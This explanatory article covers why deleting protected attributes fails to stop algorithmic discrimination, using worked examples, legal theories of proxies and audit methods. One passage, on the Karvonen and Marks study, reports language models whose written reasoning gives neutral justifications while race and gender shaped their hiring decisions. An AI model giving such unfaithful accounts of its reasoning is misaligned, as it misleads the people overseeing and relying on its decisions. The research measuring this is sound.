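# The proxy problem: why removing protected attributes fails to stop algorithmic discrimination

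## How a model recovers a trait it was never given

Banks, insurers and employers use predictive models to decide who gets a loan, what a policy costs and which applicants to interview. In many of these decisions, the law forbids them to rely on certain traits, called protected attributes, such as race, sex, disability and genetic risk. The proxy problem is that removing these attributes from the data, the obvious way to comply, often changes very little. Other facts about a person, such as an address or purchase history, carry much of the same information, so a model without the attribute can treat the groups almost as differently as a model with it.

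People exploited this long before machine learning. In the mid-twentieth century, American states and the federal government barred banks and insurers from discriminating by race. Many firms responded by refusing to serve neighbourhoods where most residents were Black, a practice known as redlining. They publicly gave other reasons, but *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) says that in many cases they used a customer's neighbourhood to infer race. Insurance textbooks of the 1950s warned underwriters, the staff who assess applicants' risk, that it was important to establish race and ethnicity. Studies have since found that redlining did not accurately reflect how risky the excluded areas were.

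US law recognises two main categories of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. It includes deliberate redlining, even though neighbourhood is not itself a protected attribute. Disparate impact means a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever anyone intended. European law draws a roughly similar line between direct and indirect discrimination.

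### Deleting the attribute

Computer scientists call removing protected attributes from a model's inputs "fairness through unawareness". *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) describes it as the first idea that comes to mind, and notes that people often credit it with avoiding disparate treatment, since the model does not take group membership as an input. Another attraction is that a lender can guarantee that an algorithm never received a particular column of data, as Gillis and Spiess (2019) point out in *Big Data and Discrimination*. A mortgage broker who meets a customer face to face, by contrast, sees the customer's race, and nobody can later rule out that it influenced the price.

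A developer builds a predictive model from records of past cases. Each record contains features, which are data about a person such as income or postcode, and a target, which is the outcome to predict, such as whether the person repaid. In training, a program searches for the rule that best predicts the target from the features, and the firm then applies that rule to new people. The search doesn't rely on any theory about why a feature should matter, so postcode goes into the rule if it improves the predictions.

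(The word "proxy" has another use in this field, which concerns the target. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a US health-care algorithm which used health spending to measure medical need underestimated the needs of Black patients, because the system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. The remedy there is a better target. Deleting features is beside the point.)

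Johnson's *Algorithmic Bias* (2020) uses a toy program to show that a program can be biased without a biased rule in its code. The program stores examples of people, each with an age and a label, "good with computers" or "bad with computers". To classify someone new, it finds the five stored people closest in age and takes a majority vote of their labels. This is the nearest-neighbour method, one of the simplest in machine learning. If most of the older people in the examples are labelled "bad", a new older person will get that label too. The code contains no rule that older people are bad with computers, so the stereotype comes from how the examples are labelled.

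Johnson then replaces age with how much a person trusts Fox News, an American television channel whose viewers had a median age of 65. She assumes for simplicity that trust rises with age. Older people therefore still cluster at one end of the scale, and the program still labels them as bad with computers, even though the data no longer includes their age.

Bad data collection could produce the lopsided examples. A programmer might gather them at a library on the day when high-school students are teaching residents of an assisted-living home to use social media, or the person who labels them might be prejudiced. But a careful random sample will show the same pattern if older people in that society really are worse with computers on average, for whatever reason. Johnson suspects that many real cases are like this. She uses the term "Proxy Problem" for the failure of filters on the sensitive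 attribute, and argues that also discouraging the use of its correlates risks making the model less accurate.

### Redundant encoding and omitted variables

In Johnson's example, trust in Fox News is a redundant encoding of age. A redundant encoding is information about a protected attribute that is also present in other features, so deleting the attribute does not remove it. The term appears in *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), whose appendix is a "catalog of evils" that a fair classifier should prevent. One entry is replacing an explicit test for group membership with one that is essentially equivalent in practice. The paper gives redlining as a well-known example.

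They were more worried about online records. They argued that when a company has months or years of someone's activity, evidence of group membership may be spread through the whole history rather than contained in any one item. Deleting the Facebook fields for a gay man's sex and for whether he is interested in men or women almost surely does not hide that he is gay, because a 2009 study had already predicted this from the sexual preferences of men's male friends. The big difference from redlining, where the firms knew what the neighbourhood stood for, is that such an encoding can have a discriminatory effect without anyone recognising it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) used the same term in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* when they dismissed fairness through unawareness as ineffective. They credited the point to a 2008 paper by Dino Pedreschi and colleagues, so the observation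 is at least three years older than the catalog.

Redundant encoding keeps the information in the data, and a model uses it because of an ordinary statistical effect that economists call omitted-variable bias. If a model leaves out something that helps predict the outcome, any included feature that correlates with the missing one will absorb part of its effect. Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor, economists whom Prince and Schwarcz quote, describe proxy effects in these terms, with zip code partly standing in for race when race is left out.

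An invented example shows the size of the effect. Groups A and B are the same size, but 20% of A's members default on their loans, compared with 10% of B's. Zone 1 is home to 90% of A, and zone 2 to 90% of B. The zone itself doesn't affect default, so a member of A has a 20% risk of default in either zone.

A lender now trains a blind model, which receives each person's zone but not their group. Nine-tenths of the people in zone 1 belong to A, so the default rate there is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 19%. In zone 2 it is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 10 = 11%. These rates are the most accurate scores a model can give from zones alone, and training will produce them. Group A's average score is then 0.9 × 19 + 0.1 × 11 = 18.2%, and group B's is 11.8%. The difference between these averages, the group gap, is 6.4 points. A model that received the group would have a gap of 10 points.

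The same thing can be written as a regression:

default rate = a + b × zone + c × group

Here zone is 1 for zone 1 and 0 for zone 2, and group is 1 for A and 0 for B. The coefficient on zone, b, is zero, and the coefficient on group, c, is 10 points. If the model leaves out group, the coefficient on zone changes from b to b + c × d, where d is the share of zone 1 residents who belong to A minus the same share in zone 2. Since d is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, living in zone 1 appears to add 8 points of risk, the difference between 19% and 11%. If the model includes group again, the coefficient on zone returns to zero.

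Removing group membership from the model also changes which people get inaccurate scores. A member of B in zone 1 gets a score of 19%, nearly double B's default rate, while a member of A in zone 2 gets 11%, well below A's default rate. The model that used group membership would have avoided both errors, but it would have given every member of A the higher score.

A data set with only one feature is unrealistically sparse. Suppose the lender adds a second feature that also splits the groups nine to one, and that the two features are independent within each group. Of every 82 people for whom both features indicate A, 81 belong to A, and the model scores them at 19.9%. When the features disagree, a person is equally likely to belong to either group, and the score is 15%. The gap between the groups rises to 7.8 points. A third feature of the same kind raises it to 9.0.

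| Data in the model | Average score, A | Average score, B | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 15.0% | 0 |
| Zone | 18.2% | 11.8% | 6.4 points |
| Two such features | 18.9% | 11.1% | 7.8 points |
| Three such features | 19.5% | 10.5% | 9.0 points |
| The group itself | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0 points |

Suppose a regulator recognises zone in the three-feature model as the modern version of redlining and orders the lender to delete it. The gap falls from 9.0 points to 7.8, which is still larger than the 6.4 points that zone produced as the only feature. In real data, features also share information, as a person's street and nearest supermarket do. Adding a feature that overlaps with the others widens the gap less, but for the same reason deleting one can narrow it even less than it does here.

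### How much survives in practice

Gillis and Spiess ran the deletion experiment on data closer to a real lender's. They started with mortgage applications from the Boston area in 1990, which record the applicant's race. The data include approval decisions but not later defaults, so Gillis and Spiess simulated defaults using those decisions and realistic overall default rates. They then trained a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, on 2,000 simulated applicants with about fifty variables each, and examined its predictions for 2,000 new ones.

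When race was among the inputs, predicted default rates differed between White, Black and Hispanic applicants. Much of the difference remained after race was removed. Also removing the ten variables most closely correlated with race reduced the differences but did not eliminate them.

How much this proves depends on the simulation's assumption that race has no direct effect on default once the other characteristics are known. In the two-zone example, only the group affects the outcome, whereas in the Boston simulation the groups differ in characteristics like income and education, which drive the defaults. Removing race should therefore make little difference, and the gap that remained is not evidence that the model had reconstructed race. It does show that deleting an attribute can leave the outcome largely unchanged. The version without the ten closest correlates is more informative, because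 the remaining forty or so variables could fill in for the missing ones. Gillis and Spiess also cite a study by Andreas Fuster and colleagues that used the performance of real mortgages instead of simulated defaults and likewise found that excluding race had a limited effect.

The gap also depends on who applies. When Gillis and Spiess ran the same prediction rule on two sets of applicants, the predictions were quite similar across racial groups in the more rural parts of the Boston area but differed clearly by race in Suffolk County, which is more urban. A feature encodes race only to the extent that the two are correlated in the population being scored.

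A more direct way to measure redundant encoding is to hide the attribute and try to predict it from everything else. In 2022, Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that neural networks could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays and CT scans, which human experts cannot do from the same images. Recent work has mostly focused on language models and job applications, where the standard precaution is to remove the name.

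Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested that precaution with nameless résumés written for 100 real job advertisements in Singapore. They created 4,000 variants by adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of one of eight groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian, male or female), without changing the qualifications. They then asked language models to guess each applicant's ethnicity and gender. The models' F1 scores, which penalise both misses and false alarms and have a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender.

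Removing the additions showed which ones revealed each trait. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could infer ethnicity almost perfectly from the languages an applicant spoke, but its score fell to 0.130 with no additions. No single addition revealed gender. The model scored 0.474, close to guessing, when it saw only languages. Adding activities raised the score to 0.774, volunteering raised it to 0.861, and hobbies raised it to 0.980. As in the two-zone arithmetic, cues that were weak alone added up.

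Tan and colleagues based these additions on stereotypes so that they would be recognisable, such as building custom PCs for men and baking pastries for women. Human volunteers who saw all of the additions did about as well as the models. The scores are therefore closer to an upper bound than to a typical case, and the researchers say that subtler, naturally occurring cues may behave differently.

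Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, looked for cues that nobody had deliberately inserted. They took 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company and paired each with 40 names, male and female, German and Turkish. Five small language models then wrote a résumé for every pair, 1,200 per model. The researchers removed the names and neutralised gendered nouns, changing *Beraterin* (a female consultant), for example, to *Berater*. They then trained a simple classifier on the frequencies of the remaining words.

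A language model wrote résumés from profiles that contained no gender, so the only sign of gender was the male or female name attached to each one. After the names were deleted, a classifier could still reliably tell which résumés had been written under a male name and which under a female one, because the language model had chosen differently among equivalent, formally neutral words. Ethnicity left a much weaker trace, so the effect is not equally strong for every trait.

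Dialect is another cue that remains after a name is removed. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) compared how 19 models rate texts in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English, a variety with its own consistent grammar. All 19 rated the writers of the African American Vernacular English texts as less professional in tone, less educated and less hireable, and the difference in hireability was statistically significant in 14 of the models. This pattern was far more uniform than the one the study found when names signalled race.

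### Recoverable and used

A trait can be easy to recover and still make no difference to a model's predictions. If the two zones stay the same but both groups default at 15%, a person's zone still identifies their group nine times in ten, but the model gives everyone a score of 15% and the gap between groups is zero. Leininger and colleagues trained their classifier only to identify gender. A model trained to predict job performance, for example, would pick up the same word choices only if they helped it predict performance.

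A feature that correlates with a trait can be useful for other reasons. Car and home insurers in the United States set prices partly by credit history, which predicts claims. Poor and minority customers have lower credit scores on average, and critics say the scores stand in for race and income. Prince and Schwarcz call a feature a proxy only if its usefulness comes at least partly from its correlation with the trait. They find the criticism plausible on its face but not supported by the data so far. Much of the evidence suggests that credit history predicts claims because it measures how careful people are.

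The dialect results are similarly ambiguous. A model might infer that a writer is Black and mark the writer down for it, or it might mark down any variety of English that lacks prestige. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) addresses this question by extending dialect tests to Nigerian English. These tests present a model with sentences that have the same meaning in two dialects and compare the probabilities it gives to stereotypical adjectives. This isolates the effect of dialect but cannot by itself show whether race or prestige causes it. The distinction matters a good deal for anyone who wants to call the dialect a proxy for race, though it may matter little to a person who is denied an interview.

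Tan and colleagues come closer, because they measured decisions as well as guesses. When 18 models compared or scored the résumés, those with Chinese male markers most often ranked highest, and those with Indian and Malay markers tended to rank lowest. In head-to-head comparisons, the average win rates of the best-treated and worst-treated groups differed by about 6.5 percentage points. Some markers, such as a robotics club, may reflect an applicant's skills. But in a further test, the résumés differed only in the stated language, which no job required, and the Chinese-associated version still won most often in all four models tested.

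The best evidence that a model can use an inferred trait comes from intervening on its internals. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added one line to anonymised résumés saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown or Emory), and they chose colleges of broadly similar standing from the same two cities. That line was enough to bias the models' decisions about whom to interview.

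A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and a concept often corresponds to a particular direction in the space they define. Karvonen and Marks located a direction for race by comparing a model's internal numbers for Black and White people in a separate, synthetic set of texts that had nothing to do with the colleges. While the model processed the résumés, they shifted its internal numbers to the neutral midpoint along that direction. This significantly reduced the bias, though it should have changed little if the colleges had mattered only for their prestige or location. Karvonen and Marks concede that they cannot show race to be the only mechanism, but the result is hard to explain if race played no part.

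Karvonen and Marks also used names to signal race and gender. Across their experiments, the models favoured Black and female applicants, the opposite of what the Singapore and dialect studies would suggest, and interview rates differed by up to 12%. When the models were made to write out their reasoning before deciding, they gave neutral-sounding justifications with no sign that race or gender had played a part.

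## When a feature counts as a proxy

Income correlates with race, height with sex, and taste in music with age. If a correlation with a protected attribute were enough to make a feature a proxy, almost everything a lender could ask would be one, and a ban on proxies would rule out almost all prediction. In 2020 Johnson still used the word in this loose sense, for innocuous-looking attributes that correlate with sensitive ones. But a programmer who wants to remove every racial proxy from a data set needs a narrower meaning, and *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, calls the definition "far from obvious".

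Johnson later named this question the hard proxy problem, to distinguish it from the practical problem of keeping proxies out of a model. Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, adopts the name in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (2025), a draft she presented at New York University that October. She sorts the existing answers into statistical, historical and intentional accounts, and tests each on the same two cases.

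Prince and Schwarcz invented the first case. A life insurer's model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns to make genetic testing for BRCA variants more available to African Americans. These variants greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. The insurer told its program only to minimise future claims, and may not know that the model uses the group at all. (The federal law on genetic discrimination covers health insurers and employers, while state rules for life insurers vary, so the example needs a state that forbids life insurers to use genetic information.)

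The second case comes from Hellman, who calls it unintentional redlining. A bank's algorithm has no data on applicants' race and uses postcode to predict who will repay a loan. As a result, the bank rejects Black and Latino borrowers disproportionately often, although nobody there intended to exclude them.

### Where the predictive power comes from

Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination as a practice that has a disparate impact and whose usefulness to the firm derives "at least in part" from that impact. Firms that practiced redlining met this definition intentionally, because they wanted to exclude Black customers. A firm can also meet it unknowingly if the protected attribute helps predict something the firm has a legitimate interest in and the firm has no more direct way to measure it with neutral data.

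One can test for this by adding the protected attribute to the model and checking whether the feature still predicts anything. If the insurer in the Facebook case knew every applicant's genetic risk of cancer, group membership would probably stop predicting claims, because a member is no more likely to die early than a non-member with the same risk. Membership was useful only as a sign of genetic risk, so it is a proxy for it.

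On this account, the group is probably not a proxy for race. Membership predicts claims because people with a family history of these cancers are more likely to join, and Prince and Schwarcz expect it to predict them just as well in a model that includes race. But many of the group's members are Black, so the higher premiums fall disproportionately on Black customers, and that harm is still a disparate impact.

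That "probably" depends on the stated assumption that variables like income or access to healthcare explain any racial difference in life expectancy. The insurer's model would also have to contain those variables. If it omits them, race still predicts early death, and because group membership is evidence of race, some of membership's predictive value comes from race.

Prince and Schwarcz divide proxy discrimination into three types, according to why the protected attribute predicts the outcome:

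- **Causal:** the attribute itself brings about the outcome. The gene for Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, shortens lives, so anything that reveals who carries it will improve a life insurer's predictions.
- **Opaque:** the attribute predicts the outcome through something that the firm cannot readily identify or measure. Sex predicts car accidents, perhaps because women on average drive more carefully, but insurers have traditionally had no data on carefulness.
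- **Indirect:** the attribute stands in for something measurable that is missing from the data. If height matters for a job and the employer hasn't recorded it, sex will help predict who can do the work.

A protected attribute is "directly predictive" when the available neutral data cannot capture its predictive power more directly. Prince and Schwarcz argue that unintentional proxy discrimination by a model is "virtually inevitable" for such attributes. Training will give weight to any feature that encodes the attribute, because the neutral data do not directly supply the information it carries about the target. If a regulator bans the most obvious proxies, the model will rely on less obvious ones. Prince and Schwarcz think human decision-makers, by contrast, seldom discriminate by proxy unintentionally, and that scrutiny of a few obvious candidates such as zip code can usually prevent it.

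The argument applies only when the data are rich enough to encode the attribute. A life insurer that knows only an applicant's age and whether they smoke cannot identify carriers of the Huntington's gene, whatever algorithm it uses. Prince and Schwarcz are writing about firms with far more data, and they expect the problem to grow as firms collect more.

They concede that better data can also help with the opaque and indirect types. An employer who records height no longer gains anything from guessing sex, and an insurer with records of how each customer actually drives has less use for signs that the customer is a man. The effect depends on which data the firm adds. In the lending example with two zones, each new feature revealed more about group membership and widened the gap between the groups, whereas a driving record measures the behaviour that sex was standing in for. Better data doesn't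 help in this way with the causal type. The most direct measure of Huntington's risk is the gene itself, which is the information the law is meant to keep from the insurer.

Prince and Schwarcz argue largely from hypothetical cases. The Facebook group is invented, although they cite a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission about a flaw that would have let a program collect the membership lists of private groups. They also cite a 2017 study of real data, which Schwarcz wrote with Darcy Steeg Morris and Joshua Teitelbaum. It found that one car insurer's credit-based scores had no disparate impact by income, so they could not have been a proxy for it. The inevitability argument is convincing about what a model will do under the stated conditions, but it leaves open how often real firms meet them.

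### The postcode objection

Hellman agrees that the Facebook group feels like a proxy for genetic risk, but argues that this account gets the postcode case wrong. The account defines a proxy as a feature that stops predicting the outcome once the model includes the protected attribute. Postcode correlates with wealth and income as well as race, and both of these predict repayment, so postcode would still predict repayment to a significant degree in a model that included race. Under this definition, postcode is not a proxy for race, even though it is the modern version of the best-known proxy in history.

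The objection works against a stricter definition than Prince and Schwarcz gave. Hellman reads them as requiring that a feature's predictive power derive *only* from its correlation with the protected attribute, but they wrote "at least in part". Her reading has some basis in their example, because they say the Facebook group would likely cease to be predictive altogether. It also matches the US Federal Reserve's definition, which requires a feature to predict the target only through its association with the group, according to *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a paper on detecting proxies. But Prince and Schwarcz's two examples are extremes, one in which the feature loses all its predictive power and one in which it loses none, whereas postcode would lose some.

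Changing the numbers in the two-zone example shows how much the wording matters. Nine-tenths of A still live in zone 1 and nine-tenths of B in zone 2, but now zone has its own effect on default. The base default rate is 10%, living in zone 1 adds 4 percentage points, and belonging to A adds 5. A blind model estimates a default rate of 10 + 4 + 0.9 × 5 = 18.5% in zone 1 and 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 10.5% in zone 2, a difference of 8 points. If the lender adds group to the model, the estimated effect of zone falls to 4 points.

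Half of the zone's apparent effect came from its correlation with the group. Zone still predicts default when the model includes group, so it isn't a proxy under the "only" definition. It is a proxy under the "at least in part" definition, and the postcode in Hellman's case probably is too.

So the original wording survives her objection, but it is broad. The part of a feature's effect that comes from the protected attribute is the product c × d from the earlier regression, here 5 × 0.8 = 4 points. It is zero only if the attribute adds nothing to the prediction (c = 0) or doesn't correlate with the feature (d = 0). Read literally, "at least in part" covers every feature that correlates with an attribute, as long as the attribute still adds something to the prediction. That is narrower than correlation alone, but for race in lending or sex in car insurance, it could still cover most of the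 data a firm holds.

A definition could require that a substantial share of the feature's usefulness come from the protected attribute, but someone would have to choose the share. Whether a feature counts as a proxy would also depend on what other data the lender has. If race predicts repayment only through income and wealth, a lender that measures both accurately will find that race adds nothing to the prediction, so postcode does not count as a proxy for race. The same postcode does count as a proxy at a lender without those figures.

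### Proxies with a history

Many people would say that postcode is tied to race in America because of how neighbourhoods came to be segregated, whatever a regression shows. Hellman once proposed, and then criticised, a similar account, in which a feature is a proxy if it correlates with a protected attribute and a history of discrimination or injustice explains the correlation.

Johnson's theory, in *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2025), goes further and requires no present correlation between the feature and the protected class. In the wording Hellman quotes, a feature is a proxy for a protected class when its use picks out the people it does because of "a causal-explanatory chain that is initiated by acts of discrimination" against members of that class. Johnson considers the focus on correlation, in both computer science and disparate impact law, "a red herring".

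The paper's subtitle, *Proxies Aren't Intentional, They're Intentional*, is a pun. In ordinary English "intentional" means deliberate, but philosophers also use it to mean being about something, as a belief or a map is. Johnson asks what makes a decision that uses only neutral features still a decision about race. She rejected two answers in a 2021 talk on an early version of the paper, according to the abstract published by YFile, York University's news site. The first, which she finds too intellectual, relies on the decision-maker's intentions, and the second reduces everything to statistical correlation.

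Johnson draws on anti-individualism, the view in the philosophy of mind that what a mental state represents depends partly on things outside the person's head. Photographs work in a similar way. A photograph of one identical twin resembles both twins equally, but it is a picture of the one who stood in front of the camera. In Johnson's view, a feature likewise represents race because discriminatory practices against a racial group produced the pattern it picks up.

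This handles the postcode case without requiring intent or a threshold. A formerly redlined district could count as a proxy for race even after its population had changed, if lenders still avoided the area because of damage that redlining did. Tests on current data would not reveal such a proxy.

The Facebook group is a harder case for the historical account. Hellman uses a simpler version, a support group for people with a particular genetic disease, and points out that they would seek each other out even in a society that had never discriminated against them. The historical account therefore seems to exclude a clear proxy for genetic risk. Prince and Schwarcz's original group gives an odder result. If Black Americans have worse access to BRCA testing because of past discrimination in medicine, then discrimination partly explains why the group exists and who belongs to it. Under Johnson's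 theory, membership could then be a proxy for race and not for genetic risk, the reverse of Prince and Schwarcz's verdict.

The historical account is also broad. Hellman notes that it would make income a proxy for race, since past discrimination helps explain who has a low income. The same is true of wealth, and plausibly of schooling and home ownership. A lender would have trouble finding a useful feature without such a history.

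### Proxies by intent

US constitutional law defines proxies much more narrowly. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave military veterans a lifetime preference for state civil service jobs. The armed forces had excluded women from most positions, and 97.7% of veterans were men. The Court held that the preference was not disparate treatment of women unless the legislature had adopted it "because of" its adverse effect on them, not "in spite of" it. Under this test, veteran status counts as a proxy for sex only if someone chose it for that purpose.

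Neither of the two test cases involves a proxy on this account, because the insurer wanted fewer claims and the bank wanted its loans repaid. Hellman concludes that machine learning would involve almost no proxies, except where a person deliberately told a program to use a neutral feature to exclude a protected group. Prince and Schwarcz assume that an AI cannot intentionally discriminate on its own, so they wanted a definition that didn't depend on intent.

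The intent rule is incomplete even for human decisions. It requires intent for a feature to count as a proxy, but existing law is unclear about whether intent is enough. In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down the use of race in university admissions. Suppose that, to admit more Black and Latino students, a university now prefers applicants whose parents did not go to college. Like a redlining bank, it has chosen a neutral feature because it correlates with race, though for the opposite purpose. American lawyers disagree about whether this is legal.

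### Treating a feature as the attribute

Each account misses a case that at least some people would call a proxy. Hellman doesn't think a cleverer definition will fix this, because people use the word for several real relationships and no fact settles which one is the correct meaning. She thinks people who ask whether membership in the Facebook group is a proxy are really asking whether charging members more should be treated like charging people more for their genes. When we call a feature a proxy, in the sense that matters for discrimination, we are saying that it should be treated as if it were the protected attribute. Using it then requires the same strong justification, but it isn't automatically wrong, because even using a protected attribute is occasionally justified.

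Hellman criticizes Johnson on the same basis. Johnson means to describe what proxies are, not to say how anyone should treat them. Yet she chooses between theories partly by asking whether a case feels "morally dubious", assuming that if it does, the feature must have some robust connection to the protected class. Hellman suspects that such feelings reflect a judgment about whether the feature ought to be treated like the protected attribute. If so, Johnson has already been working on the moral question.

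Johnson defends the method, in a passage Hellman quotes, as a fallible heuristic that is useful because intuitions are strongest in morally dubious cases. This is reasonable up to a point, since people find gas leaks by smell without believing that a leak is a smell. But an engineer can confirm the leak with a meter, and Hellman objects that proxies have no such independent check. She allows that Johnson may have an answer, but Johnson's list of publications from March 2026 does not include one.

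Hellman thinks that deciding whether a feature is a proxy requires answering two further controversial questions. One is what it means to treat someone worse *because of* a protected attribute. Hellman takes a distinction between reasons and causes from the philosopher Lily Hu. Suppose Jack sincerely rejects race as a factor in hiring, but unconsciously sees a Black candidate, Jamal, as less qualified because of his race, and hires a White candidate instead. Jack has discriminated by race if "because of" refers to whatever caused his decision, but not if it refers to the reasons he himself would recognise.

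Anyone who takes the first view has to accept the intent account, since an algorithm has no reasons of its own. Hellman allows that some algorithmic processes might be enough like acting for a reason, but doesn't pursue the argument. On the second view, the statistical, historical and intentional accounts all remain possible, because each can describe a causal path from the attribute through the feature to the decision.

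Hellman argues that the law protects some attributes and not others because treating people differently by race or sex is more likely to express contempt for them than treating them differently by, say, the first letter of their surname. She combines this with the causal view of discrimination to get a working test for proxies. The protected attribute must help cause the outcome through the feature, and using the feature must express something similar to using the attribute itself.

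She applies the test to a hiring model that marks down graduates of two women's colleges, Wellesley and Smith. Sex affects who attends Wellesley, and because it is widely known as a women's college, rejecting its graduates expresses much the same thing as rejecting women. Attending Wellesley is therefore a proxy for sex. Being the first in one's family to go to college is not a proxy for race, even when a university uses it to increase racial diversity, because a preference for such applicants is much less likely to demean anyone. Postcode falls between these two cases, and she finds it plausible that it is a proxy for race. Her reason, unlike Johnson's, is that people today associate lending by neighbourhood with racism. The history matters only because it created that association.

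If courts treat a proxy as the protected attribute itself, they have less need to decide where the attribute ends. An employer who refuses to hire wheelchair users might be using a proxy for disability, or wheelchair use might be part of what disability is. Hu similarly argues that some of the correlations a model finds are part of what it is, socially, to be Black.

Hellman does not claim to have shown that her answers to the two questions are correct, and the second fits machine learning awkwardly. Many of the patterns that models use lack the public meanings that Wellesley and postcode have. For example, slight differences in wording can let a classifier tell résumés written under female names from those written under male ones. If a hiring model marked applicants down for that wording, sex would have helped cause the result, but it is hard to see what rejecting the wording would express,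 because hardly anyone would recognise it as female. By Hellman's test it would probably not be a proxy for sex, although a woman who lost an interview because of it would be no better off than the Wellesley graduate.

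## Detecting proxies and removing their effect

Even after settling on a definition of "proxy", an auditor can seldom find the proxies in a real model by reading through its list of inputs. Prince and Schwarcz suggest that a program might identify carriers of harmful BRCA variants by combining where people go, what they look at online and what they buy, none of which looks medical. Researchers have therefore devised tests that examine the model's inner workings, and others that examine only its decisions.

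### Proxy use inside a model

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, treat a model as a program built from smaller calculations. They search for a calculation that is closely associated with the protected attribute and also influences the final output, and they call this combination proxy use.

One of their examples, a bank that hides its redlining, shows why it helps to inspect the program itself. The bank serves two mostly White postcodes and two mostly Black ones. In the White postcodes, it approves only applicants who are keen to borrow. In the Black postcodes, it approves only those who aren't, so its offers go to people who will probably turn them down. If half the applicants in every postcode are keen, both groups have an approval rate of 50%, and comparing approval rates doesn't reveal the discrimination. But one step in the program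 checks whether the applicant lives in a Black postcode, and the decision depends on the result.

Datta and colleagues score the association between a calculation's result and the protected attribute from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other). To measure the calculation's influence, they replace one person's result with that of someone chosen at random, and calculate how often the decision changes. Suppose the bank's postcodes indicate race perfectly and the two racial groups are the same size. The association is then 1, and the influence is 0.5, because a random applicant comes from the other type of postcode half the time, and the swap then always reverses the decision. The auditor sets a threshold for each measure, and a person decides whether each calculation that exceeds both thresholds is acceptable.

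The association has to run in both directions, so race must also predict the result of the step. A program with enough inputs can predict almost any trait from all of them together, so a one-way test would flag nearly every model. A bank that groups one White and one Black postcode together as "suburbs" could work out an applicant's race from the postcode, but its rule doesn't use the postcode that way, so it passes the test.

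Datta and colleagues tried the method on the Adult data set, which records the demographic details of about 48,000 people and whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. They imagined a bank that lends to people with high predicted incomes and deletes gender from the data before training its model. The resulting model was a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, and its first question was about relationship status. Two of the possible values were "husband" and "wife", so this question revealed most people's gender.

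Datta and colleagues also wrote a repair program, which replaces parts of a model with constants until no unacceptable part exceeds both thresholds, while keeping the loss of accuracy as small as possible. In this case it kept the relationship question but removed a question about education from one of the branches below it, which left relationship status with much less influence on the decision. They say the ideal solution would have been to remove the gendered values from the relationship field.

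The search has two large gaps. It can miss many weak proxies that are powerful together, and a deep neural network written out in this form would be far too big to search. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) closed the first gap for linear regression, a simple type of model that adds up one term for each input. Its method lets a component include all, part or none of each term, and uses an optimisation program to find the most influential component above a given level of association. It measures association as the squared correlation with the protected attribute, and influence as the component's variance divided by the variance of the whole prediction.

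They tested this on a model that predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities from 90 variables, none of which measured race directly. The single variable most closely associated with a community's racial make-up had an association score of 0.73. A component made from 58 variables had an association score of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. Exempting any one variable from the search made little difference, because the others formed proxies that were nearly as strong.

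In a second test, Yeom and colleagues found little proxy use in a model that Chicago's police used to score people's risk of being involved in a shooting. They didn't have the model, so they fitted a regression that captured roughly 80% of the variation in its scores for about 290,000 people. No component whose association with race was much above 0.04 had appreciable influence. Much of the remaining proxy use came from a variable for gang membership, which they considered a plausible cause of involvement in violence and therefore a good candidate for exemption. The method can't show whether the police recorded gang membership fairly, so whoever grants the exemption has to judge that.

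### Measuring what the output reveals

People outside a firm can rarely inspect its model. Swisher (2026), in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, an essay in the *Stanford Law Review*, proposes a test that needs only the model's decisions and the protected attributes of the people concerned. It uses mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. (Datta and colleagues' association score is a rescaled version of it.) The formula is:

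I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) × log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ]

X is the protected attribute, Y is the model's output, and p(x,y) is the share of people with a particular combination of the two. The sum runs over all combinations. If the output is unrelated to the attribute, p(x,y) equals p(x) × p(y) for every combination, so every logarithm is zero and the total is zero. For two groups of equal size and a yes-or-no output, the total reaches its maximum of 1 bit when each person's group can be determined from the output.

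In Swisher's example, a hiring model recommends 400 of 500 White applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. Recommended White applicants and rejected Black applicants each make up 40% of the total, and the other two combinations make up 10% each. If race and the recommendation were unrelated, all four would be 25%. The mutual information between them is therefore 2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25), or about 0.278 bits.

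Under Swisher's proposal, the law would presume that a model discriminates by proxy if this figure exceeded, say, 0.1 bits, and the firm would have to justify using the model. A plaintiff would no longer need to work out which of a hundred features caused the disparity. Fagan's *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) similarly suggests that lawmakers develop caps on "proxy power", which it measures by regression.

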